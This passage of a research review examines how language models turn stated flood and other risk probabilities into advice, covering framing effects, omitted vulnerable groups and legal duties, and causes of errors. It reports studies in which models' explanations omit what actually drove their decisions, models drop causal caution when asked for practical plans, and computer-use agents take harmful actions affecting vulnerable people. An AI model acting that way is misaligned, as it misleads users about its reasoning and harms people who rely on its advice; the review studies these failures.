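| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 |

A model that called every flood "unlikely" would be perfectly consistent, so high consistency is not enough. Calibration scores near the middle are hard to interpret because a model that used all seven phrases at random would score about 0.5, while one that used only three, always in the right order, would score 0.56. GPT-4.1 mini's 0.57 could therefore come from a small but well-ordered vocabulary.

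A separate, more informative check compared the phrases with the probabilities experts attach to them. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, and the other models' by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 by only about 1 point.

High stakes had no systematic effect on the calibration scores. GPT-5.4 chose a single phrase for each central value, and its scores hardly varied between contexts. The context affected the other models' scores, but in no consistent direction.

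This result is convincing for GPT-5.4 but weaker for the rest, because calibration measures only the order of the phrases within a context. A model could use stronger phrases for floods than for restaurants at the same probabilities and still score equally well on both. The six contexts also differ in many ways besides their stakes, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that the design is too unbalanced for a firm test. High stakes may instead affect whether a model answers at all. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to put a probability into words when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

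Even well-chosen phrases leave out information that a planner needs. The experiment had ten central values and only seven phrases, so GPT-5.4 must have used the same phrase for some different probabilities. A planner who sees only the phrase may not be able to tell which side of the action threshold the forecast was on. The lowest central value was 5 per cent, so the study cannot show how models would describe a 2 per cent chance of flooding.

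The models were much worse at describing how certain a forecast was. None scored above 0.40, and most called nearly every forecast "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Stating the relevant figures in the prompt did not help. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers scored its answers against the spread of the distribution, but this was still far below its score for likelihood. For a planner deciding whether to wait for the next forecast, the range of estimates is more useful than a model's description of it.

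### Chances of success and chances of failure

A likelihood given as a number can also be framed in different ways, because a 30 per cent chance that the river floods is also a 70 per cent chance that it does not. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of rewording in their 240 scenarios about personal decisions. For example, they changed a 60 per cent chance that an investment would lead to a good result (the gain wording) to a 40 per cent chance that it would not (the loss wording).

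| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed between "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| All seven | 32.4% | 0.6% |

The loss wording made the models more reluctant to recommend the proposed action. Of the answers that changed, 60 per cent went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and another 32 per cent went from "yes" to "uncertain". In a flood the risk comes mainly from staying, so mentioning the chance of flooding might make a model more likely to recommend evacuation, but this is an inference from a different kind of decision.

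Random variation explains little of this. Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models more conversational versions of the prompts several times. Repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for answers to the gain and loss wordings.

Stating both probabilities in the same sentence reduced the disagreement to 6.7 per cent, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced it only to 22.8 per cent. A planner can make the advice more consistent, though not necessarily better, by stating both probabilities, as in "a 30 per cent chance that the river floods and a 70 per cent chance that it does not".

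Some of the changes may have been reasonable, since a person who chooses to mention the chance of failure may be hinting at a worry, and a helpful adviser could respond to it. "Uncertain" was often a fair answer because the scenarios left out most of the drawbacks and benefits, but both versions left them out, so the omission alone cannot justify answering "uncertain" to one and "no" to the other.

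The missing payoffs may also explain an apparent conflict with the gambling experiments. Ge and colleagues found that leading reasoning models barely reacted to gain and loss wording, yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, changed their recommendations in a third of cases here. Ge and colleagues gave every payoff, so a model could calculate which option was better. Here the models had no payoffs to calculate from and could answer "uncertain", so the wording could have had more influence.

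*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026) is closer to an emergency because it describes outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Six models that answer directly chose between a safe option and a gamble, and they picked the safe option more often when the prompt mentioned lives saved than when it mentioned lives lost. In some conditions, the models could first open up to two, three or four of seven cards with more information, such as the worst case. The cards narrowed the gap between the wordings in most models, but of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, the gap fell within 10 percentage points in only two, remained clearly larger in ten and was inconclusive in six. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. A planner can't rely on background detail to cancel out the effect of wording, at least with models of this type.

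### Separating wording from likelihood

Framing effects can spoil an experiment on how advice responds to likelihood. Suppose a model recommends evacuation at the following rates, which are invented for illustration.

| Chance of flood | Prompt states the chance of flooding | Prompt states the chance of staying dry |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |

With either wording, raising the chance of a flood from 10 to 30 per cent increases how often the model recommends evacuation by 20 percentage points. Suppose a researcher changes the wording as well, comparing "a 10 per cent chance of flooding" with "a 70 per cent chance of staying dry". The model recommends evacuation half the time in both cases, so the likelihood seems to have no effect. If the researcher instead compares "a 90 per cent chance of staying dry" with "a 30 per cent chance of flooding", evacuation recommendations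 rise from 30 to 70 per cent, and the effect seems twice as large as it is.

Keeping to one wording avoids this error, but the result may apply only to that wording. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5. The loss wording raised the average rating by 0.54 points when the chance of a good outcome was 20 per cent, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80 per cent. The rating must therefore have fallen by about 0.43 points more under the loss wording as the chance of a good outcome rose from 20 to 80 per cent. A researcher who used only the loss wording would conclude that the models were more sensitive to likelihood than one who used only the gain wording. Testing the full range of probabilities in both wordings would reveal the difference.

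Changing the period over which the likelihood is stated can mislead in the same way. A 1 per cent chance of a flood each year is the same risk to the river town as a 26 per cent chance over 30 years, though the second number is 26 times as large. Suppose one prompt gives the annual figure and another gives the 30-year figure, and both describe the same barrier, with the same cost and a life of 30 years. If the model recommends building the barrier only when given the 30-year figure, it is responding to the larger number, since the flood is no more likely.

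## What does the advice leave out when the stated risk is lower?

Advice about a flood includes reasons, people to look after first and legal duties as well as a recommendation. These details may change with the stated probability even if the recommendation does not. At a 30 per cent chance of flooding, a model's advice to the river town might include a check on its nursing home and a reminder of the operator's duty of care, while at 2 per cent it might cover only drains and forecasts. Some people claim that models generally mention legal liability and vulnerable groups less often when the stated risk is lower. Vulnerable groups are people whom a hazard would harm more or who can protect themselves less, such as young children, frail older people and disabled people.

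No published study appears to have tested this claim directly by giving a model the same hazard at several likelihoods and counting these mentions, so it is not known whether the effect exists or how large it is. A proper test would need clear rules for what counts as a mention, a check that different coders apply them consistently, and a record of each answer's length. Several existing studies have some of these features.

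### What researchers have counted

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. Each model plays a professional about to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with a new tool for emergency triage, and decides whether to inspect a safety report first. The prompt gives a 10, 40 or 70 per cent chance that the report contains a problem, and varies how serious the problem would be and what the inspection costs. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gave a decision and three to five sentences of reasoning. Because the length is fixed, a model can't mention fewer things at 10 per cent just by writing a much shorter answer.

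Gemini 3.6 Flash then gave each explanation a single label. For decisions to inspect, the labels were expected value, obligation (which covered legal, ethical and professional duties) and general caution. None covered vulnerable groups. Two people independently coded 90 of the explanations. They agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time and with Gemini 92 to 94 per cent of the time. Nearly all the explanations had the same label, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80 per cent.

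Gemini labelled between 92 and 100 per cent of the explanations for inspecting as expected value. It checked the labels in order and stopped at the first that fitted, so an explanation that weighed costs against benefits and also mentioned a legal duty counted only as expected value. The results therefore can't show how often models mentioned legal duties, and Tafveez doesn't report the labels separately for each probability. Such a count would also have been hard to interpret, because the most serious problem described in the prompts was bias against a protected group that created "legal exposure", so a model could mention bias and legal risk just by repeating the question.

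Tafveez also shows that what a model mentions is an unreliable guide to what influences its decision. In a follow-up experiment, Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changed one fact and asked again. When the stated probability rose to 70 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the rise in at least 92 per cent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 per cent of cases. By contrast, replacing vague background records with a named report changed 48 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, but only 20 to 68 per cent of explanations mentioned the change. Removing the duty to fix any problem changed 64 per cent of o3's decisions, and the explanations often left that out too. Tafveez chose cases in which each change was likely to matter, so these rates do not describe the models' behaviour in general, but they do show that a model can act on a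 legal duty without mentioning it.

Payne found a similar mismatch in the experiment with championship games and border disputes. Two models coded whether each explanation calculated expected values, and their codes agreed almost perfectly. Whether a model calculated expected values had little to do with how strongly the story's framing affected its choices.

*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to count mentions. The researchers asked 17 models 35 general questions about accessibility, such as how to design public spaces for people with different disabilities. For each of nine categories of disability, GPT-4.1 had to quote any passage that mentioned it and score its depth from 0 (no mention) to 3 (several specific kinds of support). A second model scored the same answers as a check.

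On average, the models' answers covered between 44 and 64 per cent of the nine categories. Most models often mentioned vision, hearing and mobility, but few mentioned speech impairments in more than 30 per cent of their answers. The questions were explicitly about disability, so a prompt about a flood might produce even fewer mentions. However, Dash and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens, about 400 words, which leaves little room to cover every category. The models are also old now, and many are small.

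The depth score would be useful in a flood experiment. A model might write "consider vulnerable residents" when the stated risk is 2 per cent and "send two wheelchair-accessible buses to the nursing home by noon" when it is 30 per cent. Both would add the same amount to a simple count, although only the second gives the planner a specific action to take.

Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance*, used prompts much closer to a real emergency. In each prompt, someone who has just received an official alert asks how to stay safe. That person is a pregnant woman, a mother with a toddler, a person who is hard of hearing or an older person with dementia. None of the three open models tested gave reliably consistent answers to typed and spoken versions of the same question, and the differences between the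 two were larger for people with access needs. But because the prompts name the vulnerable person, the results cannot show whether a model would consider such people unprompted. The study also compares only text with speech, so it doesn't show how advice changes with the likelihood of a hazard.

### Shorter answers and sensible priorities

A model may mention fewer things when the stated risk is 2 per cent because its answer is shorter. Suppose it writes 600 words at 30 per cent, with six mentions of vulnerable people, and 200 words at 2 per cent, with two mentions. The count has fallen by two-thirds, but the rate is still one mention per hundred words.

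Asking for a short response can have a large effect on whether a model raises a risk. In *Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Large Language Models*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models raise environmental risks that the user has not asked about. They wrote 1,068 innocent questions whose obvious answers could cause damage, such as how to promote a firework display on a beach. A good answer either suggested a safer alternative or warned of the specific harm. The researchers asked each question unchanged, then with a request for a short response, and finally with both that request and an instruction to be aware of consequences "such as environmental harm or legal violations" and warn users about them. The table shows the share of good answers in English.

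| Model | Full answer | Short answer | Short answer with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 71% | 86% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 69% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 33% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58% | 30% | 70% |

Shortening the answers also made models more likely to suggest something harmful with no warning. The share of such answers rose from 5 to 15 per cent for GPT-5, and from 17–24 per cent to 43–48 per cent for the other models.

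The models could often identify the risks they left out. When a question named the harmful act, 69 per cent of Gemini's short answers warned of the specific damage. The reminder also reversed most or all of the drop in warnings for every model except Doubao, although it listed the kinds of harm to look for and may have made the answers longer. It also led four of the five models to give more warnings that were vague or irrelevant.

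GPT-5 coded all the answers, including its own, which may have raised its scores. People agreed with its coding in 94 per cent of 200 sampled cases, so the large effect of brevity is unlikely to be a coding error. The study concerns environmental damage and does not vary the likelihood of a hazard. Even so, it shows that researchers running an experiment on floods would have to control for answer length, because they could otherwise mistake brevity for indifference.

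Leaving something out can also be sensible. If the right advice at 2 per cent is to keep watching the river, a paragraph about liability for a botched evacuation would only distract the planner. Omissions are harder to justify when people need a long time to move. A nursing home may have to book ambulances and find beds a day or more before everyone else leaves, when the forecast is often less certain. By the time the chance of a flood reaches 30 per cent, it may be too late to move the residents safely, so the advice at 2 per cent should at least include preparing to move them.

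An experiment could show neglect only if the missing detail changes the right answer. Researchers could ask a model for a plan of fixed length for a town with a 2 per cent chance of flooding, then add a nursing home that is worth preparing whenever the chance is above 1 per cent. If the model neither mentions the residents nor changes its plan, it has neglected them. If it recommends preparing the home without explaining why, its advice is sound but its explanation is incomplete. The researchers would then repeat the test at 30 per cent, because if the model ignores the home at both levels, the lower likelihood does not explain the omission. They could also ask directly who would need extra help, to check whether the model can identify the residents when prompted.

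### Advice that is safe for most people

Advice can mention a hazard and still not suit the person who needs it. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, which first appeared as *Safe for Whom?* (2025). GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered everyday questions about health and money without knowing anything about the user. Another model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for an unspecified person and then for specific people described in profiles written by professionals. The profiles described low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation.

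| What the rating model knew about the user | Health advice, average for each model | Financial advice, average for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 to 5.1 | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1 to 5.4 | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0 to 4.5 | 4.4 to 4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

The same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on this scale once o3 was told that the user was highly vulnerable.

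The size of the drop is uncertain. The instructions allowed o3 to give highly vulnerable users a score one point lower than the other rules implied, which could account for about half of the difference. Kempermann and colleagues also did not check the ratings against human experts' ratings, and they advise caution about the exact numbers.

In one of their cases, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia asks how to lose weight without a gym. The model tells her to eat less, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist, all of which could trigger a relapse. At the end, it advises people with "a history of disordered eating" to consult a professional. A researcher who counted mentions of vulnerable groups would record that the model had considered this one, although its main advice was dangerous for her.

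In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from about 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point lower when o3 saw the full profile than when it did not. Scores did not differ significantly between facts that users said they would disclose and facts that professionals considered most important, probably because the two lists were nearly the same. By analogy, a planner who mentions a nursing home may get somewhat better advice, but can't assume that it covers everything the residents need.

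This study also doesn't vary the likelihood of a hazard. The rating model estimated how likely the advice was to cause harm, which is different from a stated chance of flooding.

Models that operate a computer on a user's behalf can fail vulnerable people through their actions as well as their words. In *SEAM* (2026), ten model set-ups of this kind took the harmful action in an average of 65 per cent of the cases involving vulnerable people. This was the highest rate among six groups of harm, though the rate for harm to the physical environment was nearly as high, at 63 per cent. Rates varied far more between set-ups than between groups, ranging from 19 to 94 per cent in the cases involving vulnerable people.

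### What the law can require at 2 per cent

Legal liability does not disappear when a hazard is unlikely. In the United States, a well-known test of negligence comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

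$$B < P \times L$$

This formula is a legal version of the action threshold, since it requires the precaution whenever *P* is greater than *B/L*. Courts more often ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula is one way to make that question precise.

Suppose a nursing home faces a 2 per cent chance that a storm will cut power to its air conditioning for several days. The heat would cause deaths and injuries that a court would value at $10 million, so the expected loss is $200,000. The home could hire a backup generator for $20,000. It could instead evacuate, which would cost $100,000 for transport and staff and cause an average of $150,000 in harm to residents, because moving frail people is dangerous. Assume that either measure would prevent the whole loss from the heat.

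| Precaution | Burden | Expected loss prevented | Required by the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | $20,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Evacuation | $250,000 | $200,000 | No |

The generator is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2 per cent. Evacuation would be worthwhile only above 2.5 per cent, and only if the home had no generator. A model that replied "2 per cent is low, so monitor the forecast" would be right not to recommend evacuation but would leave out the generator, which is worth ten times its cost at that probability.

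Statutes and regulations can also impose duties that apply at any probability. *Sheltering in Danger* (2018), by the Senate Finance Committee's minority staff, describes rules that the federal agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid finalised in September 2016. They require nursing homes in these public insurance programmes to prepare for emergencies. A home needs an emergency plan whether the forecast gives a 2 or a 30 per cent chance of a flood, so advice that drops this duty at the lower figure is wrong however small the expected loss is.

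Homes had until November 2017 to comply with the rules. Hurricane Irma reached Florida on 10 September, two months before that deadline, and dislodged a fuse on a transformer pole that served the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a 150-bed nursing home. According to NBC Miami, the air conditioning lost power but the rest of the building did not. The temperature inside rose to an estimated 99°F (37°C) or higher. Seven residents died within six and a half hours in the early morning of 13 September, and one had a body temperature of 109.9°F (43.3°C) shortly after death. In all, 12 residents died from heat complications, and the county medical examiner ruled their deaths homicides.

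The Senate staff concluded that the deaths were preventable. A hospital was next door, and the home's improvised use of portable coolers had made conditions worse. A planner who asked a model only about wind or flooding could easily have missed this danger. One particular fuse was unlikely to fail, but losing power was not unlikely, since more than three-quarters of electricity customers in South Florida lost it. A hazard's stated probability can therefore be much lower than the chance that something connected with it will harm vulnerable people.

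Prosecutors charged the home's administrator, Jorge Carballo, with nine counts of manslaughter, for which he faced up to 15 years in prison. The judge acquitted him in February 2023, in the third week of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. The judge found that Carballo's employees had provided care and that prosecutors had not proved Carballo should have known the patients' lives were in danger (Associated Press, 2023). The judge also found too little evidence of "reckless or wanton" conduct, according to the ruling quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Florida nursing home owner acquitted in patients' deaths*.

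Prosecutors asked the judge to reconsider, but he refused the following Monday (Spencer, 2023, *Judge upholds acquittal in 9 hurricane nursing home deaths*). The chief prosecutor accepted the decision but strongly disagreed with much of it (Broward State Attorney's Office, 2023, *Statement regarding the Hollywood Hills nursing home ruling*). The acquittal does not mean that the home took reasonable precautions, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil negligence claim, and usually more serious fault.

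Despite these deaths, the Senate Finance Committee minority staff accept that staying can be the best option for a nursing home, because it spares frail residents the stress of a move, and most of the homes that stayed during Irma and Hurricane Harvey had no serious trouble. But several Texas homes that stayed during Harvey flooded and had to evacuate mid-storm, which put their residents at further risk. Rescuers brought 15 older people out of one assisted living home after photographs showed residents sitting in waist-deep water. These cases show how a late evacuation can endanger people, but they don't establish how often well-planned evacuations cause harm.

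According to the Senate staff, a nursing home can stay put safely only if it has enough supplies, backup power and climate control, trained staff, and the ability to reconsider quickly if conditions change. Advice to stay when the stated risk is 2 per cent is therefore incomplete unless it covers these preparations and when to reconsider.

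## Why do models misjudge stated risks, and what reduces the errors?

Suppose a model recommends waiting at a 10 per cent chance of flooding, although the river town's action threshold is 5 per cent. It may have picked up a human habit from its training text. It may have turned "10 per cent" into "unlikely" and reacted to the word. Its developers may have trained it to give the practical or agreeable answer a planner seems to want. Or it may have done the sum correctly and then ignored the result. Several of these explanations can be true of one model, but they lead to different predictions about its behaviour.

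| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human judgements | The errors resemble people's, and change when people's would |
| Reaction to words | The errors appear with words such as "unlikely" and shrink when the prompt gives only numbers |
| Training that rewards practical or agreeable answers | Caution falls when the user asks for a usable plan |
| A calculation that does not reach the recommendation | The action contradicts the model's own probability, even when the prompt states every cost |

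No study appears to have compared all four on a disaster, so the evidence comes from gambles, business advice and other decisions.

### Do models copy human judgements?

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining). Developers then train it on example requests and answers (instruction tuning), and usually on people's ratings of its answers. If models absorb biases from human text, those biases should come from pretraining and remain when the instruction examples change.

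In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own and each other's instruction examples, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction examples. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

The resemblance was loose. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means completely separate ones, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction examples scored 0.03. A bias that begins in pretraining may also differ from human biases. People tend to give extra weight to certain outcomes, and so did T5 after its original instruction tuning, but OLMo showed the opposite tendency.

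A model can closely match human choices without learning from human text, so resemblance to people is weak evidence of imitation. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained a tiny model on a million sums such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, with no sentences and no human choices. After training, its internal activity accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in people's choices between gambles, up from 21 per cent before. The model never chose between gambles itself, so this result does not show that it reasoned like a person.

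### The St. Petersburg game

In June, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, looked for imitation with a puzzle about 300 years old. A player pays a fee, and someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each further toss is half as likely to be the last but pays twice as much, so each adds $1 to the average prize:

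$$\frac12\times2+\frac14\times4+\frac18\times8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

The sum has no limit, so a player who cared only about expected value would pay any fee. People usually offer well below $25.

The researchers asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the most they would pay. The models had to answer with only a number, and most had their reasoning modes switched off. At the higher of two randomness settings, 26 models gave a finite bid, and the median was $10.

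A model could produce this human-like result just by having learned that sensible answers to this puzzle are small, so Huang and colleagues changed the game in four ways and checked whether the model's bids moved the way people's bids tend to.

| Version | Human-like response | Models that went to the mathematical limit instead |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | Bid less than in the original game | 26 of 28 (limit: $21) |
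| 100 plays, with $10,000 to spend | Bid more than for one play, but less than the maximum | 13 of 28 (limit: $100 a play) |
| Total wealth of $100 or $10,000 | Bid somewhat more when richer | 13 of 28 (limit: all the money) |
| A low-, middle- or high-paid job | Bid more as pay rises | None |

The $21 is the expected value of the shortened game. Each of the 20 tosses adds $1, and a run of 20 tails adds the last $1 because it pays $1,048,576 and has a one in 1,048,576 chance of happening. In the version with jobs, only six of the 28 models raised their bids steadily from a crop sorter to a nurse to a computer manager. The other 22 gave bids that were flat or out of order.

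Many of the bids were inconsistent. For the same run of tosses, the shortened game never pays more than the original, so nobody should pay more to play it. The reported figures imply that at least 11 models bid $10 or less for the original and $21 or more for the shortened version. They probably gave the customary answer to the original game, which is a famous puzzle, and calculated the expected payout of the shortened one, where it is finite. If they had weighed the risk as people do, most would have lowered their bids when the game was shortened.

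Telling the models to "imagine you are a human" helped only a little. At the lower randomness setting, it raised the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 (28 models in four versions), and 73 patterns did not change. Huang and colleagues took their human patterns from earlier research and did not give people the same prompts, so the counts depend on how they defined "human-like". They acknowledge that the experiment cannot show what inside the models caused the behaviour.

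A flood has a finite expected loss, so it resembles the shortened game more than the original. These results suggest that when a planner supplies the probability and the costs, a model is more likely to calculate than to copy a human habit.

### Do words cause the errors?

A model that reacts to words could give poor advice even if it understands them as people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of human readers and puts "unlikely" at about 20 per cent and "very unlikely" at about 12. Both are well above the river town's 5 per cent threshold. If "unlikely" means 20 per cent, a model that recommends waiting because a flood is unlikely accepts an average loss of 4 units to save 1.

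Wang and colleagues found that some models weighed the same lotteries differently when the probabilities were given in words instead of percentages, so the wording can change their choices. Petridis and colleagues measured how models interpret such words, but not how the words affect advice.

Words such as "unlikely" in a prompt cannot explain every error. In the rescue experiment by Cohen and colleagues, every chance was given as a number, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favoured some options that would save fewer people on average. A model might translate "10 per cent" into "unlikely" and then respond to that word. Researchers could test this by writing "10 per cent" in some prompts, "unlikely" in others and "10 per cent, which is unlikely" in the rest. If adding the word to the number changed the advice, the word would have an effect of its own.

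### Does training favour practical or agreeable answers?

People who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, usable advice to a list of doubts, and training on their ratings could teach the model to leave the doubts out. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (June 2026), Okumura tested whether caution about cause and effect depends on the kind of help a user requests. An example of such caution is pointing out that a firm that adopted AI and became faster may have changed other things at the same time.

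Four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude) answered two prompts about each of six business situations. One prompt asked for an academic assessment of whether the evidence showed cause and effect, and the other asked for practical help, such as how to present a proposal to a management meeting. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim.

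Depending on the model, 92 to 100 per cent of academic answers were cautious, but only 7 to 18 per cent of practical ones were. In a second experiment, Okumura asked the models to reconsider each practical answer "from the perspective of causal relationships", and 73 to 100 per cent of the revised answers were cautious. The models could therefore answer practical questions cautiously, but usually did not do so unprompted.

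The two versions differed in content as well as purpose. The full prompts show that five of the six practical versions left out the statistics, although the paper describes the statistical content of the two versions as identical. For example, the academic question about job cuts included a correlation of 0.61 between spending on AI and staff reductions. The practical one only asked how to structure an argument for using AI to cut staff, so the model had no statistical evidence to question.

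The sixth practical version repeated its statistic, a 40 per cent cut in the time taken to write reports, and included the question "How should we judge this?" Of its 40 answers, 34 were cautious, compared with one of 200 for the other five versions. Those five left out the statistic and asked for a plan, and either difference could explain the gap. The request to reconsider also named the subject that the scoring checked for.

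The experiment supports a conclusion only about causal claims. Its prompts were all in Japanese, were about the adoption of AI, and included no probability for any hazard. The experiment also did not vary the models' training, so it cannot show that training caused the difference. A similar test for floods would give a model the same 10 per cent chance of flooding and the same costs twice, asking it once whether waiting was justified and once to write an announcement that the town would wait.

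Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made newer models' answers to questions about preferences more human-like. Newer models were about 23 percentage points less likely than older ones to answer these questions rationally, but about 41 points more likely to answer rationally on questions about beliefs, such as how much a small sample can prove. If human ratings simply made models more like people, both kinds of answer should have become more human-like. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of this training, because all twelve models had received it and the newer ones differed in size and data.

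The St. Petersburg study makes a closer comparison, of three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning. At the lower randomness setting, the tuned versions bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, but 30 of 42 response patterns stayed the same. Later training can therefore make answers look more cautious while changing little about how the models respond to the risk. The study compares only one family of models this way, and it does not separate the effect of learning to give agreeable answers from other effects of training.

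### Does the calculation reach the recommendation?

Huang and colleagues also had the models state the expected value of the St. Petersburg game before bidding. In the original game, 23 of the 28 still gave finite bids, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on the randomness setting. A small bid is defensible because nobody could pay out an unlimited prize, so these bids don't necessarily show that the calculation had no influence on the decision.

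Yamin and colleagues ran a cleaner test in October 2026, using decisions that had one correct answer for any given probability. Six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families read prompts that described a case, such as a machine that might fail, and gave the payoffs. Each model chose whether to act and reported a probability alongside its choice.

When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Larger models did hardly any better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the error rate to 5–8 per cent for three of the models, but the smaller ones still got 15 per cent or more wrong. Reactions to words such as "unlikely" don't explain these errors well, because each model had just stated its probability as a number.

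The models also erred before choosing, by changing their probability estimates once the payoffs appeared. When they answered directly, the estimates shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Higher stakes should change the threshold for acting, not the estimated chance that the machine will fail.

The best-supported of the four explanations, at least for small models that answer directly, is that they fail to complete the calculation. This also fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that most of the choices that would have saved fewer people disappeared when the prompt stated the average number saved.

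### Warning a model about known biases

Bini and colleagues tested whether telling their twelve models about these errors would prevent them. The simplest prompt told each model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard theory in which a person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share on preferences by 3.9 points.

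They then tried to improve on the rational-investor prompt with two longer versions, using three questions based on prospect theory.

| Addition to the rational-investor prompt | Change in rational answers |
|---|---|
| A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility | No clear effect (estimate: −10 points) |
| A summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them | −29 points |

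The procedure told the models to list every outcome, value each one, weight the values by their probabilities and add them up. The warning summarised Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and ended by telling the model, as a rational investor, to avoid the mistakes the paper described. The warning increased human-like answers, the errors it was meant to prevent, by about 20 points.

Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The warning also contained a mistake. Its summary, written by GPT-4o, attributes buying insurance to people's tendency to give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities. In prospect theory, people buy insurance against rare disasters because they give small probabilities too much weight. One of the three questions was about this pattern, so a correct summary might have done less harm. The models may also have followed the long description of human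 behaviour more closely than the single sentence telling them to avoid it.

These results do not directly show whether models would give better or worse advice about floods. Bini and colleagues counted consistent risk aversion as rational, even when both options had the same expected value, so their scores do not measure how closely a model follows expected loss. The models tested are also old. Still, a planner cannot assume that a longer warning is safer than a short instruction, or that a model will avoid a bias just because the prompt describes it.

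### Training a model to act on its own probability

Yamin and colleagues went further and trained their six models to make the calculation. They use an example with a 30 per cent chance of an event. Acting costs 20 if the event does not happen, and holding back costs 80 if it does. The expected cost of each choice is its cost when wrong multiplied by the chance of being wrong:

$$\text{act: }0.70\times20=14\qquad\qquad\text{hold: }0.30\times80=24$$

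Acting is cheaper by 10, although the event will probably not happen. The threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 20 per cent.

The training presented each problem in eight versions that sounded different but had the same threshold. Three of them would look like this if both costs in the example were five times as large.

| Version | Acting | Holding | Average result of acting at 30% | Average result of holding at 30% |
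|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Pay 100 to prevent a loss of 500 | Lose 500 if the event happens | −100 | −150 |
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 for cover of 500 | Bear the loss of 500 if the event happens | −100 | −150 |
| Betting | Stake 100 to gain 400 if the event happens | Neither win nor lose | +50 | 0 |

Acting is better by 50 in every version, so a model that buys the insurance but declines the bet is reacting to how the choice is described. The other five versions included a trading contract, a choice between a flat fee and payment by results, and one that stated only how many times worse one mistake was than the other.

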